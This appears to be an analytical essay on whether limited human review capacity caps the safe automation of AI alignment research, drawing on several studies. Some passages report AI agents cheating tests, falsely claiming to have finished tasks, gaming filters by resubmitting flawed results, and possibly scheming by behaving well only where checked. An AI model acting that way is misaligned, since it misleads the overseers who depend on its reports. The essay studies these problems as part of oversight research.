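A detection rate measured on planted errors can overstate what a checker adds, because the producer may already have removed the errors that are easy to find. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 errors. Its underlying model can detect 900 of them, and the other 100 come from a misunderstanding that the model can't detect. A test that planted a random sample of these errors would measure a detection rate of about 90%. But if the agent reviews its own work and fixes 800 of the 900 before submitting, 200 errors remain, and a checker built on the same model can find only 100 of them. Its real detection rate is 50%, and it misses 100 errors instead of the 20 that a 90% rate would imply.

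A second copy of the checker would not help, because it would have the same blind spot and miss the same 100 of the 200 flaws. Two checkers that each independently caught 90% of the flaws would together miss only two. A producer and a checker can share a blind spot even if they are different models, since both may rely on a faulty benchmark or a mistaken assumption from the same literature.

Chen and colleagues' system had this weakness, since the agents, the monitor that approved their code and the model that confirmed cheating were all Claude Opus 4.8. The held-out tests were a partly independent check, because a model's score on them did not depend on another model's judgment of the method.

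Reviews of whole papers offer some evidence that models are too lenient towards AI work. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a study in which AI reviewers gave AI-written papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while people gave the same papers 3.8. They also cite a benchmark of 45 manuscripts by automated research systems, in which automated review accepted ten. Human reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews of those ten. Neither comparison isolates the effect of errors that models share, because a model may be lenient towards human papers too.

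An AI judge can share the preferences, as well as the errors, of the AI whose work it evaluates. Inside Higher Ed reports that two Harvard researchers compared 134 human reviews of scholarly papers with reviews by Claude. GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in every pair, while three former journal editors, who looked at ten pairs, preferred it 87% of the time. These figures measure which review was preferred, and a persuasive review can still miss a serious error.

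Machine review can catch problems that an AI author misses. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, AI reviews of the agents' drafts raised many of the objections that experts later made, according to the researchers' article in AI as Normal Technology, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and carrying on. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient review tool. It also reports that ten rounds of self-review on one paper mostly returned a "weak reject", while the experts rejected the work outright. The research team spent more than a hundred hours on the agents' logs to understand what had gone wrong.

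Repeated attempts weaken a filter further. If each version of a flawed result has an independent 10% chance of passing, an agent that submits ten versions will get at least one through 65% of the time. Most of the cheating that Chen and colleagues confirmed was some form of repeated attempt. A team can limit submissions and count every rejected version as evidence against the one that finally passes.

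People can find a shared blind spot by checking a random sample of the results the machine passed, if they use a different method from the machine's. A sample of 260 is far too small to confirm that a checker catches 90% of flaws. But if it caught only 50%, as in the example above, the sample would include about three flawed results on average, compared with fewer than one if it matched its test score.

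## Does review capacity limit how far research can safely be automated?

Machine filters cut the human time that a result needs, but they rarely cut it to zero. If some human time always remains, review capacity may set a ceiling on how much research people can safely hand over to agents. The argument for such a ceiling has three premises. The version here is a reconstruction, which joins claims that different authors make separately:

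1. People may rely on a result for safety only after somebody has checked it to a set standard.
2. Checking a result to that standard takes some minimum amount of human time.
3. The people who can do the checking have a limited number of hours.

Together, these imply:

safely usable results per week ≤ reviewer hours per week ÷ human hours per result

The five reviewers in the earlier example together have 100 hours a week and need two hours per result, so they can check at most 50 a week, whether the agents finish 200 or 20,000. This limit does not determine the rate of progress, because one important result can be worth more than a hundred minor ones.

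Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, come closest to making the whole argument, though they write about the economy in general. In their model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, while limited human time and experience keep the cost of verifying the work high. They conclude that people cannot get more value from agents than they can verify. They also expect many companies to ignore the first premise, because a company that uses unverified work keeps the gains while others bear much of the risk.

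Mo accepts the first premise only for high-stakes claims, doubts that AI can take over the checking, and assumes that human capacity stays constant. Romanchuk and Bondar hold a version of the second premise, that understanding a code change takes a minimum amount of time. Chan and colleagues would not accept a fixed number of hours, because they expect automation to increase oversight capacity in some ways and reduce it in others.

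### Results that nobody relies on

Most experiments are exploratory, and the ceiling does not apply to results that nobody uses. If people rely on a share *u* of the results, then:

results agents can produce per week ≤ reviewer hours per week ÷ (*u* × human hours per result)

If *u* is 1%, the five reviewers could support 5,000 results a week instead of 50. The share can be even lower, as when Chen and colleagues selected ten of their agents' 1,601 methods, or 0.6%.

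The other methods still had some influence, because the agents read about one another's work on a shared forum. In a test on sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs), removing the forum lowered the score from 23.3% to 17.1% of the possible improvement. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, so chance may explain the difference. If the difference is real, the agents benefited from findings that only machines had checked, and a false finding could have misled them. That would mainly have wasted search effort, because the chosen method still had to pass tests that did not depend on the forum. A result that only guides the next experiment can therefore meet a lower standard than one that supports the release of a model.

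### Trust in the process

People also rely on unchecked results because they trust the process that produced them. Chan and colleagues offer the analogy of high-level programming languages, which let developers write more complex software than they could in machine instructions. A compiler translates the code into those instructions, and developers rarely read the translation, even though compilers occasionally have subtle bugs.

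*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. To judge a physics textbook, a person could work through its claims or look into the authors' reputations and the peer review. Most real judgments combine the two. For example, a reviewer may be able to catch every innocent mistake in a colleague's code but not a deliberately hidden bug. In that case, the review is good enough only if there is reason to believe the colleague is honest.

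The same output can be stronger or weaker evidence depending on who produced it. A detective may believe a detailed and consistent alibi because few suspects could invent one. If the suspect could easily invent one, the detail would prove little. Likewise, if an agent can write a polished and consistent paper about anything, those qualities are weak evidence that its research is sound.

Evidence about the process could greatly reduce the human time per result. If people spend 400 hours establishing that an agent is reliable at one kind of task, and it then produces 4,000 results of that kind, they have spent an average of six minutes on each. But it is difficult to know whether the agent will be equally reliable on work that people cannot evaluate. Carlsmith suggests testing this on problems of increasing difficulty. If there are three levels and people can judge all but the hardest, they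 can train an agent on the easiest and test it on the middle one. Success would be some evidence that the agent can also go from the middle level to the hardest.

That evidence would be worth much less if the agent were scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own), because a scheming agent might behave well only where people can check. Agents can also be unreliable without scheming. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own evaluations of two models from the first half of 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Most research tasks are not impossible, but neither an agent nor its supervisor can always tell in advance which ones are.

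### Empirical and conceptual research

People need less evidence about the research process when they can judge the output well, and some kinds of research are easier to judge than others. Carlsmith calls the easiest kind "number-go-up" research, where the main question is whether a score improved. Ordinary science involves less precise questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed or which explanation fits the data. Scientists still settle many of these by running further experiments or checking the mathematics.

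Conceptual research has no such test, at least not before people need the answer. Carlsmith's examples include philosophy and thinking about the distant future, where people can only reflect and argue. He defines the category by how people can evaluate the work, so Einstein's theory of relativity does not belong in it, despite its original ideas, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

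Much alignment research consists of experiments on AI models, and Carlsmith expects people to evaluate it about as well as they evaluate biology or physics. He is more worried about conceptual alignment research, such as judging a plan for controlling systems that nobody has built yet. Experts can spend years on such questions and still disagree. For such questions, the premise that checking takes some minimum amount of human time may be too optimistic, because no number of hours would satisfy a demanding standard.

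How much review capacity limits safe automation depends on how much conceptual research people need. Carlsmith's near-term goal is an AI system that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. He is cautiously optimistic that people can reach it without major conceptual advances that they cannot test. But he accepts that the decision to trust such a system would be partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one judgment of risk.

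Carlsmith also points out that human evaluation need not slow research down. Agents could keep working while people evaluate their output and step in only when they find a problem. This works best when reviewers are close behind the agents. If agents finish 200 results a week and reviewers are 30 weeks behind, the agents will have produced another 6,000 results by the time reviewers find a flawed one, and some of those may depend on it.

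### From checking results to designing evaluations

When an automatic score can show whether a method works, people may not have to judge each method themselves. Wen and colleagues conclude from their weak-to-strong experiment that designing evaluations is replacing proposing and testing ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research. Designing evaluations here means finding data and measures that agents can optimise without overfitting (learning the quirks of a test instead of solving the problem).

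An evaluation can score many results, so its cost per result falls as agents produce more:

human hours per result = *D* ÷ *N* + *r*

Here *D* is the time people spend designing and validating the evaluation, *N* is the number of results it scores, and *r* is the time they still spend on each result. Chen and colleagues needed 40 to 60 benchmarks for their ten alignment failures, including the benchmarks hidden from the agents and assuming no two failures shared a benchmark. If each benchmark took 20 hours to validate, the total would be 800 to 1,200 hours, or 30 to 45 minutes for each of the 1,601 methods. With ten times as many methods, the same total would be less than five minutes per method.

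Results like these require almost no human time each, so the limit is the number of questions that people can prepare for agents. On the same assumptions, each new alignment failure would take 80 to 120 hours to validate, so the five reviewers could add about one a week. More agents would search each question more thoroughly but would not help people prepare the next one.

Wen and colleagues' experience suggests that preparing a question can be difficult. They included equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs at each difficulty level of their coding dataset, so that an agent could not guess the answer from the difficulty. The agents still found other shortcuts in both the coding and mathematics data, so Wen and colleagues ran the main search only on the chat data.

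Evaluations also need maintenance. Chen and colleagues note that benchmarks have to be adapted to each model because old tasks become too easy for more capable models. Some requirements may also be hard to score. Wen and colleagues give the example of whether a method runs efficiently on a company's hardware and fits its existing systems.

Agents might take over some of this design work. Chen and colleagues propose a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test for it. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a flaw in a measure designed by an agent would spread to all the research that optimises it. Because other research would rely on such a measure, it is one of the first results that people should check. Checking it still takes human time, but much less than checking every method that uses it.

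AI can also help people judge work that has no reliable score, an approach known as scalable oversight. One method is to split a difficult judgment into easier parts. Another is to have two AI systems debate a claim in front of a human judge, who may then have to decide only one disputed step. Carlsmith doubts that such methods can make up for every lack of expertise. He thinks a huge team of ordinary online workers would probably fail to evaluate new research in string theory, even with the task broken down and AI systems debating it. Experts have a much easier task when they judge research at the level of other experts' work. For them, scalable oversight could raise the limit on how much research they can review by reducing the hours each result takes, but a limit would remain as long as a person had to judge some part of each result.

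### How reviewers' time could grow or shrink

Reviewers have a limited number of hours in any one week, but that number could change a lot over several years. Spending more money is one way to increase it. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, not counting the graphics processors. At those rates, a laboratory that gave up about 38 agent-hours could afford one more hour of an expert's time, if an expert was available.

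Experts who can check AI work may become harder to find. Catalini and colleagues describe a "missing junior loop", in which companies automate the routine work that once taught beginners their profession, which leaves fewer people who can verify the work of machines. They also expect senior experts to help train their own replacements by turning what they know into data for AI systems.

A shortage of this kind would develop slowly. A laboratory with 40 qualified reviewers might lose 10% of them each year and hire four juniors a year to replace them, each needing three years of training. If it stopped hiring juniors, it would still have 40 reviewers three years later, because those already in training would continue to qualify. Five years after that, it would have about 24. Once managers noticed the decline, they would need another three years to train replacements.

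The number of reviewers also may not show the loss of hands-on knowledge that Chan and colleagues worry about. If that loss means a check takes three hours instead of two, the five reviewers' capacity falls from 50 results a week to 33, even though nobody has left. Chan and colleagues add that if companies keep only a few researchers, a handful of people could end up making decisions about dangerous capabilities with little to restrain them.

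The loss of skill is still a prediction, which Catalini and colleagues derive from an economic model. They also expect AI to speed up learning by giving people simulated practice. The data that experts create may also lead to better automatic checkers. Review capacity will grow or shrink depending partly on whether laboratories keep training people whose routine work they no longer need.

### Errors that more review would not catch

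Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that alignment research could go badly wrong even with extensive human review. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to produce the evidence that the next generation is safe. People and agents combine this evidence into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. Even assuming that the agents doing the research are not scheming, Bowkis and colleagues expect these assessments to contain serious errors, because some of the tasks have no clear criteria for success and human judgment on them is systematically flawed.

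One reason is that developers train agents on human approval. This removes mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they don't. In a made-up batch of 1,000 results, 90 have ordinary flaws, of which reviewers catch 80%, and ten have flaws that reviewers never catch:

| | Ordinary flaws | Hidden flaws | Flaws left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on approval | 90 | 10 | 28 |
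| After training removes most ordinary flaws | 9 | 10 | about 12 |
| The same, with reviewers catching 95% of ordinary flaws | 9 | 10 | about 10 |
| If training also adds hidden flaws | 9 | 30 | about 32 |

After training, most of the remaining flaws are hidden, and giving reviewers more time removes hardly any of them. But the total number of flaws has fallen from 28 to 12, so the research as a whole can improve even as a larger share of its flaws falls where reviewers don't look. The research would get worse only if training also created hidden flaws, as in the last row. This could happen if agents learn to make weak work look convincing. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect this but do not measure it, and they acknowledge that many errors by current models are still relatively easy to catch.

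Agents may also make mistakes that a human colleague would not. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests a model for scheming and puts the word "scheming" in the name of the test file, where the model can see it. The mistake is easy to fix, but a reviewer might never think to look for it.

### Correlated evidence

A body of evidence can mislead even if each study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming. All ten depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave, so if that theory is wrong, they could all be wrong.

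As an invented example of how large the effect can be, suppose people initially give a 20% chance that the model is scheming. The model takes ten independent tests. A scheming model passes each test half the time, and a model that is not scheming always passes. A scheming model would then pass all ten about once in 1,000 attempts, so ten passes would lower the chance that the model is scheming to about 0.02%.

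Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests share a false assumption that would let a scheming model pass all of them. After ten passes, the chance that the model is scheming is about 2.5%, which is 100 times as high as if the assumption were certain to be true. Ten more tests based on the same assumption would lower it only to about 2.4%. A team could carefully review each paper separately, approve them all, and still greatly underestimate the risk.

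More research makes such connections harder to see, because more studies could depend on one another. People could ask an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most, but they would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that agents could instead run a small number of new studies designed to capture what a large body of research has found. To test how much the new studies had captured, a separate agent would try to predict the conclusions of the original research from them alone. People could then concentrate on reviewing the new studies.

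Review capacity still matters in the example, provided that reviewers use it to examine the shared assumption, which is a far better use of their time than checking another ten papers. If they reduced the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1%, the chance that the model is scheming would fall from 2.5% to about 0.3%.

### The lack of safe feedback

Science has often recovered from bad judgment because later experiments exposed the mistake. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light travelled through a substance called the aether, an idea physicists abandoned after experiments and Einstein's theory. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot count on the same correction. If they wrongly conclude that a powerful model is safe, they may discover the error only after the model's release, when it could already have caused a catastrophe.

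*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a researcher at the same institute, compares alignment research with research that makes AI more capable. A developer who wants an AI system to make money can first let it trade with imaginary funds, then with real ones, and eventually let it run a company. Each step gives more direct feedback at greater risk, but even if the last one failed, an irresponsible company could probably try again. The note likens alignment to a drug trial with no safe steps between testing in a laboratory dish and testing on a patient who may die.

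Readers of the note objected that AI has so far advanced rapidly but without large jumps, and that developers release models more often than before, so each model differs less from the last. If this continues, an error in a safety assessment might first cause trouble in a model too weak to do great harm. This objection depends on progress staying gradual and on the failure appearing in weaker models at all.

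Another commenter discussed dividing the verification among experts, with a mathematician vouching for the proofs and engineers for the system's design, but was unwilling to risk the world's safety on it. This would spread the work over more people, but someone would still have to judge whether the separately approved parts made a safe system together.

### How far the objection reaches

Chen and colleagues present their experiment as a comparatively safe kind of automation because they use benchmarks chosen in advance to measure whether a method works, which leaves less opportunity for flawed human judgment to let an error through. This is a good argument for the methods themselves but, as they acknowledge, it does not extend to research that nobody can score. Bowkis and colleagues add that even tasks that look precise involve judgment. For example, an agent that searches for dangerous behaviour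 must decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous conversation.

Carlsmith proposes automating experimental research first and using it to improve evaluation. Researchers could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and test which forms of AI assistance help people find them. They could also keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach the same results. Because the researchers already know the right answers, agents could run many such experiments without an expert judging each one.

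Bowkis and colleagues propose similar studies, including one in which an agent hides errors in a collection of papers and a second team tries to find them with AI help. The disagreement is therefore partly about how well the results of such studies would apply to new research. A method that helps people find planted errors in known research might fail on a new argument about a more capable system, and nobody could directly check whether it had worked.

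If Bowkis and colleagues are right, the ceiling formula sets the limit too high for the most important claims. When human review cannot settle a claim, the number of safely usable results is zero, however many reviewers there are. Their argument is much weaker for a training method with a clear score, because people can test the method again on new data and on other models.

### Structural barriers

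*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), an ICML position paper, argues that alignment research is limited mainly by structural barriers rather than AI capability, and that useful progress depends on building institutional capacity. Some researchers and forecasters instead expect most alignment work to happen during a critical period of six to twelve months, once agents are capable enough to do it. They assume that AI capability is the main limit, so alignment research will speed up as the risks grow.

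This conclusion agrees with the review capacity argument that more capable agents are not enough, but it suggests a different remedy. Adding reviewers would increase a laboratory's oversight capacity but barely shrink its oversight gap if nobody there had the authority to delay a release after a bad review.

The length of the critical period also affects how much review capacity can grow. If the period lasts six to twelve months, the five reviewers could do between 1,300 and 2,600 two-hour checks. A junior who needs three years of training would qualify long after the period had ended, and a new institution that took as long to set up would also be too late. If the work takes many years, a laboratory has time to train people and build institutions, but it is also more exposed to a gradual loss of expertise.

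### What each view implies for pace

Someone who accepts all three premises should limit the pace of decisions that rely on research, but not necessarily the number of experiments. If a release depends on 20 results and an expert needs two days to check each one, the checks take 320 hours. The five reviewers would need more than three weeks for each release, even if they did nothing else. A company that planned to release a model every week would have to check less, hire more reviewers or release less often.

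Those who put more weight on exploratory research and automatic scores can accept little human review of most of what agents produce. This is reasonable as long as a mistake wastes only computing time and results are tested separately before any important use. Laboratories that choose this approach still need to trace what each safety decision depends on, in case that includes an exploratory result.

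Carlsmith's view is a reason to improve the checks early, before agents take over research that people cannot yet evaluate. This reduces review capacity at first. Suppose the five reviewers spend 30 of their 100 weekly hours for ten weeks on better tools, which then reduce the time per check from two hours to one and a half. They do 150 fewer checks in that time, then gain almost 17 a week, so they catch up after another nine weeks. Improvements that make up for the lost checks within 19 weeks could be worthwhile even in a six-month critical period. Improvements that take two years to do so would help only if developers also slowed the growth of AI capabilities, which Carlsmith considers extremely important.

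The concerns of Bowkis and colleagues are a stronger reason for caution about releases than about experiments. Agents could keep running tests and searching for better methods, but a developer would have little reason to trust an agent's overall safety assessment without evidence that agents can make such judgments reliably.

A company that waits for any of these checks may fall behind one that does not. Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend liability rules that would make companies pay for the harm their unverified systems cause, and public investment in the tools and data needed for verification.
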